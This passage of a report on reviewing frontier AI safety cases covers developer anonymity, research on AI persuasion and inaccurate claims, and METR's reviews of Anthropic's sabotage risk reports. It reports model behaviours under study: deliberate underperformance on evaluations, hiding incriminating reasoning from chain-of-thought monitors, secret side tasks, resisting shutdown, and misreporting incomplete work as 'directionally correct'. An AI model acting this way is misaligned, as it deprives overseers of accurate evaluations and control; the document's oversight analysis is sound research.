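Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a reviewer of frontier AI already has a shortlist. Three independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the candidates, can identify one company among eight, while identifying one author among 2,070 would take about eleven. A safety case contains many such facts, including whether the public can download the model and whether the company sells it through its own app.

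The table lists what a regulator's editor would have to remove from a safety case to hide the developer's identity, and what the reviewer would lose as a result.

| Part of the safety case | Details that identify the developer | What the reviewer could no longer assess |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, release date, published benchmark scores | Whether other researchers have found problems with the same model |
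| Tests | Names of in-house tests, exact scores, transcripts in which the model names its maker | Whether the tests resemble real misuse, and whether outsiders got similar results |
| Safeguards | Distinctive training methods and monitoring tools | Whether attackers have already defeated them |
| Deployment | Products, customers, number of users | Who could misuse the model, and how quickly staff could withdraw it |
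| Company procedures | Risk thresholds, names of committees, past incidents | Whether staff follow the procedures under commercial pressure |
| Outside evidence | Evaluators' names, links to their reports | Whether the evaluators were competent and independent |

The reviewer could still check the definitions, the arithmetic and whether each conclusion follows from its premises. But hiding the developer's identity would mean removing the kind of detail about oversight that the outside reviewers had already found missing from DeepMind's safety case.

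Even a heavily edited case might not stay anonymous, because its risk thresholds might match those a developer has published under California's SB 53. A reviewer with access to the model could also ask it who made it.

In the NIH experiment, redaction worsened the average score of one group of white applicants from 3.89 to 4.05, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. Black applicants' scores hardly changed. Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reputation may have inflated the original scores of established scientists, who are disproportionately white. Or redaction may have removed context that reviewers needed, for instance if a leading user of a technique had relied on being well known instead of describing the method.

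If lost context is the explanation, applicants who knew reviewers would not see their names would start describing their methods in full. AI developers might do the same, which would be useful even if reviewers still guessed who they were.

### The developer's record as evidence

A reviewer can't check some of the most important statements in a safety case. A developer may write that it reported every test it ran, that its staff tried hard to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, or that it will withdraw the model if monitoring reveals a new risk. How far a reviewer should trust these statements depends partly on whether the developer's earlier ones proved accurate.

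Researchers have made similar arguments against blinding. According to *The role of author identities in peer review*, some theoretical computer scientists want to know who wrote a proof that is hard to verify, and to look more closely at work by people with a history of errors. A French grant reviewer quoted in *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* objected that a team can write a good proposal without having the resources to carry it out. Like a grant proposal, a safety case promises future work, such as monitoring the model after release.

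A simple formula shows how much a record could be worth. Suppose auditors have checked a developer's past claims to have reported every test. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method for estimating a probability from a few trials, the chance that the next claim is true is

(accurate claims + 1) / (audited claims + 2).

With no record, the chance that the next claim is accurate is 50%. It is 75% if two of two audited claims were accurate, 92% if ten of ten were, and 58% if only six of ten were. The rule assumes that the next report will be like the earlier ones and that the auditors caught every false claim. AI developers began publishing safety cases and risk reports only recently, so few can have a long audited record.

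Records can also mislead. A company that looks hard for incidents and reports them will have more on its record than one that does neither. Years without an accident can hide a hazard, as they did with the Nimrod. A good record is better evidence that a company is honest and keeps its promises than that its new model lacks a dangerous ability.

A reviewer who sees an author's name also learns how famous the author is, and fame can affect even how reviewers read the data, as it did in the experiment with the Nobel laureate. An author's record may be evidence of whether the data are genuine, but readers can judge for themselves whether the printed data support a conclusion.

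Someone still has to know the authors' names, to keep out reviewers with a conflict of interest. At one of the conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, the chair emailed reviewers lists that mixed authors who might have a conflict with them and authors picked at random, and asked them to mark the actual conflicts. The reviewers could answer without learning whose papers had been submitted. There are only a handful of AI developers, so a regulator could list all of them.

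### Revealing the name after a first judgment

Reviewers can judge a submission without knowing who wrote it, record their judgment and then learn the authors' names. The conference Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science tried this in 2023. Reviewers saw the names as soon as they submitted a review, and could then revise the review. In 56% of the 451 reviews analysed, the reviewer had reported having no idea who the authors were.

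Reviewers changed their overall score in 7.1% of these reviews, and the changes were not significantly related to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers who already knew who the authors were changed 5.5% of their scores, and those who had no idea changed 7.5%, so many of the changes probably had nothing to do with the names. But reviewers knew that researchers would study their changes, which may have discouraged them from making any. The researchers also couldn't see changes to the text of the reviews or the committee's discussions.

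One participant proposed splitting the score in two, with one score for the paper's quality and another for the reviewer's confidence that it was correct. After seeing the authors' names, reviewers could revise only the confidence score.

NASA separates the two judgments more strictly. Under its *Guidelines for Proposers to ROSES Dual-Anonymous Peer Review Programs* (2025), reviewers of research proposals aren't told who is on the team until they have rated every proposal. Each team also submits a document that names its members and describes its expertise and resources. NASA gives the panel this document only for the highest-rated proposals, and the panel then checks that the team is qualified and has the support it needs. According to slides hosted by STScI, which runs science operations for the Hubble telescope, the team's track record is still part of the evaluation.

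A safety regulator could use a similar order. Reviewers would first decide whether the argument would justify its conclusion if all its factual statements were true. They would record their answer, then open a file on the developer's past reports, audits and incidents, and decide how far to believe the statements they could not check. Reviewers who had guessed the company's identity at the start would still have to explain any change to their first answer.

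A regulator could also hide the name for only part of the case. For example, a statistician could receive results for "model A" and "model B" and check whether the developer had run enough tests and had a good reason for excluding some results. This does not require knowing who made either model. A colleague who did know could examine the deployment plan, where the details in the table matter most. This split would work best with unpublished results, because the statistician could identify a model by looking up published scores.

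### Labels on AI-written arguments

Whether reviewers should know that an AI wrote an argument is a separate question. They may know which company submitted a safety case without knowing whether its engineers or a language model drafted the text.

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups. Few people had strong views about these policies.

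Labels have a similarly weak effect in conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which set out what position it should argue for, how it should persuade, and that it should conceal its attempt to persuade.

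| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

People learned little from the label, since at least 98% of every group realized they were talking to an AI, but the instructions revealed a motive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* likewise links a model's persuasiveness to what people believe about its leanings. But a warning about motive does not always work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, warnings that an AI tended to flatter its users made participants see it as less objective but had limited effect on whether its advice swayed them.

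A label may matter more when readers have to find faults in an argument. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of online comments from 1 to 5, and told different groups different things about who had written them. Comments that contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization, got the following average ratings:

| Stated author | Rating of comments with a fallacy |
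|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None stated | 2.40 |

Ratings of sound comments were similar in all the groups, but crediting a human made participants more lenient toward bad reasoning. The AI label made them no stricter than no label did. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and an AI polished them. A developer would probably choose that description for its own safety case, even if a model had supplied much of the argument. Three language models that rated the same comments gave similar scores regardless of the label.

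These participants were members of the public reading short texts, and professional reviewers may behave differently. Safety reviewers also already know that the developer wants approval, so they would learn little from a general statement of its motive. The instructions the developer gave its AI system would be more informative, since they might include an order to play down a weak test result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such disclosures depend on what the organization chooses to report, and argue that the disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

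## How AI systems persuade through text

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants type to a chatbot or read a message from it, without hearing a voice or seeing a face. The results therefore show how persuasive an AI system can be under a text-only rule. Some of the experiments also varied the length of the text or the chance to reply, both of which other channel restrictions limit.

### Fixed messages and conversations

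The first studies used short, fixed messages. Stanford University's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes three experiments from late 2022, in which 4,829 Americans stated their support for a policy before and after reading a message. Even the early language models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could shift opinion this way.

Later studies let people reply to the AI. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The models argued for 707 positions. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. They measured persuasion as the difference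 in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Some participants only read a 200-word message from the model and could not reply. A message from GPT-4o moved them 6.1 points, compared with about 9.0 for a conversation. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. The messages therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

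The 200-word message was a third less persuasive than conversation, but the chance to reply may not explain all of the difference. Conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average, so people who chatted probably also read more text and spent longer on the issue. A fixed document of several thousand words might be more persuasive than the 200-word message, and a safety case is much longer still. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that smaller studies had not found conversation more persuasive than a fixed message.

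### Training, prompts and personal details

The same experiments tested what makes one AI system more persuasive than another.

| Change | Added persuasion (points on the 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's main training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, in openly available models | 2.3 |
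| Selecting the most persuasive reply, in companies' own models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal details about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size but differed in their post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, but it made a larger difference to persuasiveness than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

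Hackenburg and colleagues also developed post-training methods. In the more successful one, they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion.

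Personal details made models only slightly more persuasive, despite public concern about targeted messages. The researchers gave models information such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their initial view, and no method of using it added more than one point on average. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports a larger advantage in short debates. When GPT-4 had personal details and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive than its human opponent 64.4% of the time. That figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the details, so it does not contradict the smaller one.

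### Dense information

The most successful prompt told the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. It worked better than storytelling or appeals to what other people think. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible worked better than having it appeal to the participant's moral values or use deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out and listens to the other person's views.

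Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found a less consistent pattern. The study tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in two experiments, using two American policy questions: whether to raise the minimum wage, and whether immigrants without legal status should get lower tuition fees at state colleges. Half of the chatbots got the same information prompt as in the British experiments, and half were only told to persuade. The table shows how much the models in the second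 experiment raised the share of people on the chatbot's side.

| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

The information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect, and it made no clear difference on average across the four models.

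Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not shift opinion more. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, shifted it most. Chatbots that rebutted the participant or admitted uncertainty and trade-offs were less persuasive. If hedging makes an argument less persuasive, an advocate that is candid about the weaknesses of its case is at a disadvantage. But the researchers did not assign these strategies at random, and a chatbot may hedge more when talking to someone who already disagrees strongly.

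The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if dense information helps only when a model uses it well. Instructions to supply facts may strengthen one model's case but lead another model to drop a more persuasive approach.

### Human competitors and a word limit

Researchers have disagreed about whether AI is more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found no consistent difference, though results varied greatly between studies.

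Newer models have done better against human competitors. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. An AI system limited to text can therefore outdo a professional message with a human face and voice. However, the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chat had seven turns, so the experiment doesn't establish that text persuades better than video.

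Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to persuade British adults in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points, and raised more money than they did when both asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

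The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. They gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but this did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, whereas the AI had written 294 words and answered in under a second.

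With the limit, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and reported learning less. Because the researchers imposed the limit at random, unlike the counts of claims in the earlier experiments, this result is good evidence that limits on quantity can weaken an AI advocate.

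Even when limited in length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. The unrestricted systems had moved people by about 14 points compared with a control group, and the limits reduced this effect by about 4 points, or 30%. The experiment changed length and speed together, whereas a page limit on a report would restrict only length and leave its author plenty of time to choose the most persuasive claims.

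Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A reviewer who examines each argument should be able to resist the third effect. Careful reading would protect less against the other two, because the reviewer would be responding to the claims themselves.

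### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Persuading people with many claims is more dangerous when more of the claims are false. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. That version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. Selecting the most persuasive replies also lowered the accuracy of open models, but only by about two points.

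The researchers also looked at the conversations that they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and other features. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. The AI averaged 22.5 claims in each of them, of which 30% (about seven) were inaccurate. In an average conversation, it made 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people more. Models that try to produce many supporting facts may get more of them wrong. If so, a developer that trains or prompts its AI system to be convincing could get inaccurate advocacy without asking for it.

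Participants in the 2026 experiments seem to have been poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants could reread the written claims but had little reason to check them.

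### Right and wrong quiz answers

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so most of these experiments can't show whether persuasion left people better or worse informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions, which have correct answers. The main experiment had 1,242 participants. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders could earn money for succeeding, and quiz takers could win a bonus for accuracy.

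| Who tried to persuade the quiz taker | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| A person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with a human, the AI raised scores more when it argued for the correct answer and lowered them more when it argued against it.

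The AI was still somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the right answers. Working alone, quiz takers got about 30% of the questions wrong. An AI arguing for the right answers reduced those errors by roughly 41%, while one arguing for wrong answers reduced the number of correct answers by only about 22%. Quiz takers were somewhat harder to mislead because they often knew the answer or could see that an argument was weak.

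Chatting with the AI made people more confident in their answers without making them more accurate. Their average confidence was 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for people working alone. But their overall accuracy was about 69%, almost the same as without the AI, because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A reviewer could likewise feel more certain after a long exchange with an AI system without being more likely to be right.

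Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first quiz question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. About 91% of those who chatted with Claude recognized it as an AI, so its advantage did not depend on passing as human. This fits the evidence that labeling messages as AI-written does little to make them less persuasive.

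Liu and colleagues think the AI persuaded people partly by expressing more conviction than the humans did. If so, its tone is a cue that remains in written text. But in the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems used fewer emphatic words than human persuaders, and that accounting for such wording did not reduce the AI's advantage. The disagreement matters for channel restrictions because a rule requiring neutral language would remove conviction but still allow an advocate to make a long list of claims. The studies used different models and tasks, and short quiz answers leave less room for facts than a policy debate does.

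### Voice

There is much less evidence about spoken persuasion by AI. In a Brigham Young University experiment, *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. The agents all followed the same instructions, but the researchers randomly gave them a male- or female-sounding voice.

Neither voice was more persuasive overall, but agents with a female-sounding voice were less persuasive when they took a position that clashed with stereotypes about women. Agents with a male-sounding voice had no such disadvantage. A written exchange would remove this gender cue if nothing in the text indicated a gender. The experiment had no text condition, so it can't show whether an AI is more persuasive when heard than when read.

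The research on human speakers described earlier suggests that a voice or face makes an argument modestly more persuasive, but AI may differ. If much of AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it makes, speech could make it less persuasive. A 294-word reply appears on a screen at once but would take about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary pace. A rule requiring written submissions would then remove cues such as tone and accent but still let an AI advocate make many claims. Comparing the same AI system in speech and in text, with and without a word limit, would test this.

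### Professional judges

Nearly all participants in these experiments were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a political issue or a quiz. A safety reviewer may have weeks, access to documents, colleagues to consult and a duty to look for faults. Reviewers also need to decide whether particular claims are true and whether they support a conclusion, which is a different task from rating support for a policy.

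Waiting may weaken an AI's persuasive effect. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A reviewer who waits before deciding might therefore be less swayed by a conversation, but waiting would protect them less from a document they keep rereading.

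Knowing more about an issue seems to help people resist AI persuasion a little. In the 2026 experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The better-informed participants were still not experts, and the figures measure AI's advantage over humans, not how far AI moved each group.

Studies of doctors come closer to professional review. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, who answered medical questions alone and then with advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the advice, but they also gave up some correct answers because of it, and did so far more often when it came with a supporting citation.

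| Advice from the model | Doctors who were wrong and accepted correct advice | Doctors who were right and gave in to incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% |

Citations made the doctors more open to good advice but worse at telling it from bad advice. The doctors were 26 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice than incorrect advice when it had no supporting citation, but only 12 points more likely when it had one. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they had a supporting citation, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the drop.

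Explanations may not protect experts from bad AI advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the clinicians saw a visual explanation of the recommendation. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

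These results suggest that expertise alone does not protect a reader from a well-presented mistake. But the doctors expected the AI's advice to be helpful, whereas a safety reviewer knows that the developer wants approval. The doctors also had to answer the question in front of them. A reviewer can refuse to accept a claim until the developer provides the underlying data, and can give the cited source to a colleague who has not read the argument.

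## How outside reviewers and AI developers communicate today

Outside reviewers of AI companies already ask for the evidence behind a claim, usually in private. They exchange messages with the developer's staff, comment on drafts and sometimes hold calls. The developer often revises its report during the review. Each of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports has an appendix describing how the two organisations worked together. METR and Anthropic had much more contact than DeepMind had with the outside reviewers of its safety case.

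### The assurance checklist

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued in a draft pilot report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the review worked. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft, including passages it planned to remove from the public version. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared channel on the messaging service Slack. Anthropic also gave METR a parallel review by an internal team and let it talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

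METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of ten assumptions that it expected its own assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to indicate whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability the company's safety policy covers;
- nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on evaluations at any point in training, and monitoring should have caught it if it had;
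- METR could read the model's full reasoning, not a summary of it;
- Anthropic had shared everything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

A developer writing a report can leave out an awkward fact without saying anything false. When the reviewer instead writes a checklist of statements for the developer to confirm, a developer with something to hide must either refuse to confirm one or make a false statement. But several of the assumptions on the checklist cover only what the company knows, so an honest company can confirm them and still be wrong.

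To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked the company to let employees read them, so that they could object to anything they knew was inaccurate. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact other employees privately. By the time the review was published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's answers. One interview gives little protection against a misleading answer, but the method is sound because employees who haven't seen the official answers can't repeat them.

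The most useful exchange concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of trouble, but if training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. In its checklist answers, Anthropic indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer may well have been sincere, and METR's question led to its correction without anyone having to judge tone of voice.

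METR acknowledged that it had to take many answers on trust. For example, it had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR also acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that set out to game the review.

### From 23 issues to 12

METR graded its objections, which it called "issues", as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change it. The published version of the 2025 review has 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 minor and 6 significant in an earlier version.

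This fall in the number of issues does not measure how much the report improved or how far Anthropic persuaded METR, because an issue can disappear when the developer corrects its report, produces new evidence, or argues that the objection was mistaken. The total also does not show which objections are new. METR notes that some issues in the published version were not in earlier ones, and that Anthropic addressed some others in conversation or in separate written messages.

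The following table gives two invented histories that would both produce the published total.

| Step | Mostly improvement | Mostly argument |
|---|---|---|
| Issues in the earlier version | 23 | 23 |
| Anthropic corrects the report | −8 | −2 |
| Anthropic supplies new evidence | −4 | −2 |
| Anthropic argues METR out of the issue | −2 | −10 |
| METR raises new issues | +3 | +3 |
| Issues in the published version | 12 | 12 |

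Even with a breakdown like this, readers could not tell whether the review had gone well. METR might have misread a passage and been right to change its mind in response to an argument. The same problem arises when appeal judges change their minds after a hearing.

There is some direct evidence of improvement. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the information it had removed about differences in capability between its models, and the final public report includes more on this. Anthropic also wrote that drafting the report and working with its internal reviewers and METR had led it to revise its account of the threats substantially. Both accounts come from the parties themselves, but readers can find the first change in the report.

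### Issues resolved by private correspondence

METR kept better records in its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers a report on Claude Opus 4.6. The two organisations again used a Slack channel, and METR also commented in the shared draft. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised risk report on 3 March, and METR had updated its review by the next day.

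In its updated review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones in response to Anthropic's revisions, along with one that private correspondence had already resolved. It listed everything it removed, and also marked other issues that it had dropped or downgraded because of something Anthropic told it privately.

One exchange began when Anthropic observed that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that this was not much evidence unless Anthropic analysed the cause. Anthropic then explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers of the review learn that a satisfactory explanation exists, but not what it is.

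METR downgraded another issue from significant to minor. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power. METR wanted more information about the scan, and Anthropic supplied further results and described how people had checked them. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which made METR somewhat less certain until it heard that staff had done a basic check of those tasks too.

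METR defines the label for issues resolved by correspondence to cover "additional information or reasoning from Anthropic". An issue resolved by a new test result therefore gets the same label as one resolved by a well-made argument, although this is the distinction an outsider would most want to see.

What Anthropic told METR privately sometimes counted against the company. Anthropic said that its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to do this, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Private details about changes to the model's training were also part of why METR doubted that the good behaviour of the previous model, Opus 4.5, was much evidence about the new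 one. METR would be unlikely to react like this if Anthropic were simply winning it over. Anthropic still chose most of what to disclose, though METR's questions narrowed the choice.

The reasons METR dropped issues after the revisions are also ambiguous, because a developer can meet an objection by adding evidence, explaining itself better, or cutting the sentence that drew the objection. METR originally complained that Opus 4.6 often rationalised incomplete work in its written reasoning, for instance by calling a flawed result "directionally correct". It later stopped listing this as an issue with one of Anthropic's claims, but the reviewers still believed the observation and kept it in an appendix.

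METR published its reviews of both versions of the report. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review because it assesses the report as METR originally received it. The earlier review helps readers see what the revisions changed, but it already reflects two weeks of correspondence, so it does not show what METR would have concluded from the document alone.

### The survey of 16 employees

In its May 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. The main evidence was an internal survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who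 put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

Five of the 16 people initially gave answers that implied a more capable model. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR understood that all five had changed their answers. During the later review, Anthropic told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question, though the company thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered Anthropic's summary inaccurate and treated this as a significant issue. The issue came to light through private correspondence, after an earlier review of the same model had missed it.

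The survey has the same problem as METR's own issue counts, on a smaller scale. Some of the five employees may have misread the question, and others may have felt pressure to give the answer their employer wanted. METR had no reason to think there had been strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Readers of METR's reviews are in a similar position, since they see METR's summary of its conversations with Anthropic.

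METR prepared two versions of this review as well. It left the survey issue out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording, which Anthropic had not yet done. Someone who read only the updated version might not realise this, but METR explained it in an appendix and suggested a more accurate wording there.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic or demanded much more information. METR rates the rigour of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement separately, so it could agree with the conclusion while rating the argument as weak, which a single overall mark would not have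 shown.

### Vetoes, redactions and goodwill

Because METR sees confidential material under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checks each review before METR publishes it. The terms have varied.

| Publication | Main channels | Company's power over publication | Use of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Checklist, written answers, calls, Slack, one staff interview | Check for confidential material | No changes |
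| March 2026 review | Slack, comments on the draft | Redactions, and a general veto | One minor issue reworded |
| May 2026 review | Slack, a confidential supplement to the report | Redactions, and a general veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report | Access to internal models, non-public information, private reports to each company | Withdrawal without notice; redaction of the company's own non-public information | Some details removed |

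A veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it, because the reviewer knows that harsh wording might lead the company to block the whole document. Anthropic did let METR announce that it was doing the reviews, so people would have asked questions if a review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

METR also comments on what Anthropic removes from its reports. It found the redactions in the 2025 report reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, and METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information withheld in one of them with little downside. METR did not consider whether Anthropic should also have published what it revealed in private correspondence, such as the reason the model refused less often.

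METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission and resist being shut down. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the final public report, though they saw a draft a week early and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

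METR said that any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company started the process and left when it disliked the findings. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective.

METR also described how needing to stay on good terms with the companies affected the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as how hard to push back on redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it left out some criticisms of them that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. Those are reasonable grounds for cutting any sentence from a report. But if reviewers apply them more strictly to criticism than to praise, the report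 will favor the companies even if every sentence in it is true.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its willingness to publish these admissions counts in its favour. But goodwill is hard to classify as either a cue or content, because it makes reviewers slower to write down some of what they already believe, rather than persuading them that a false claim is true.

### A review by the developer's own model

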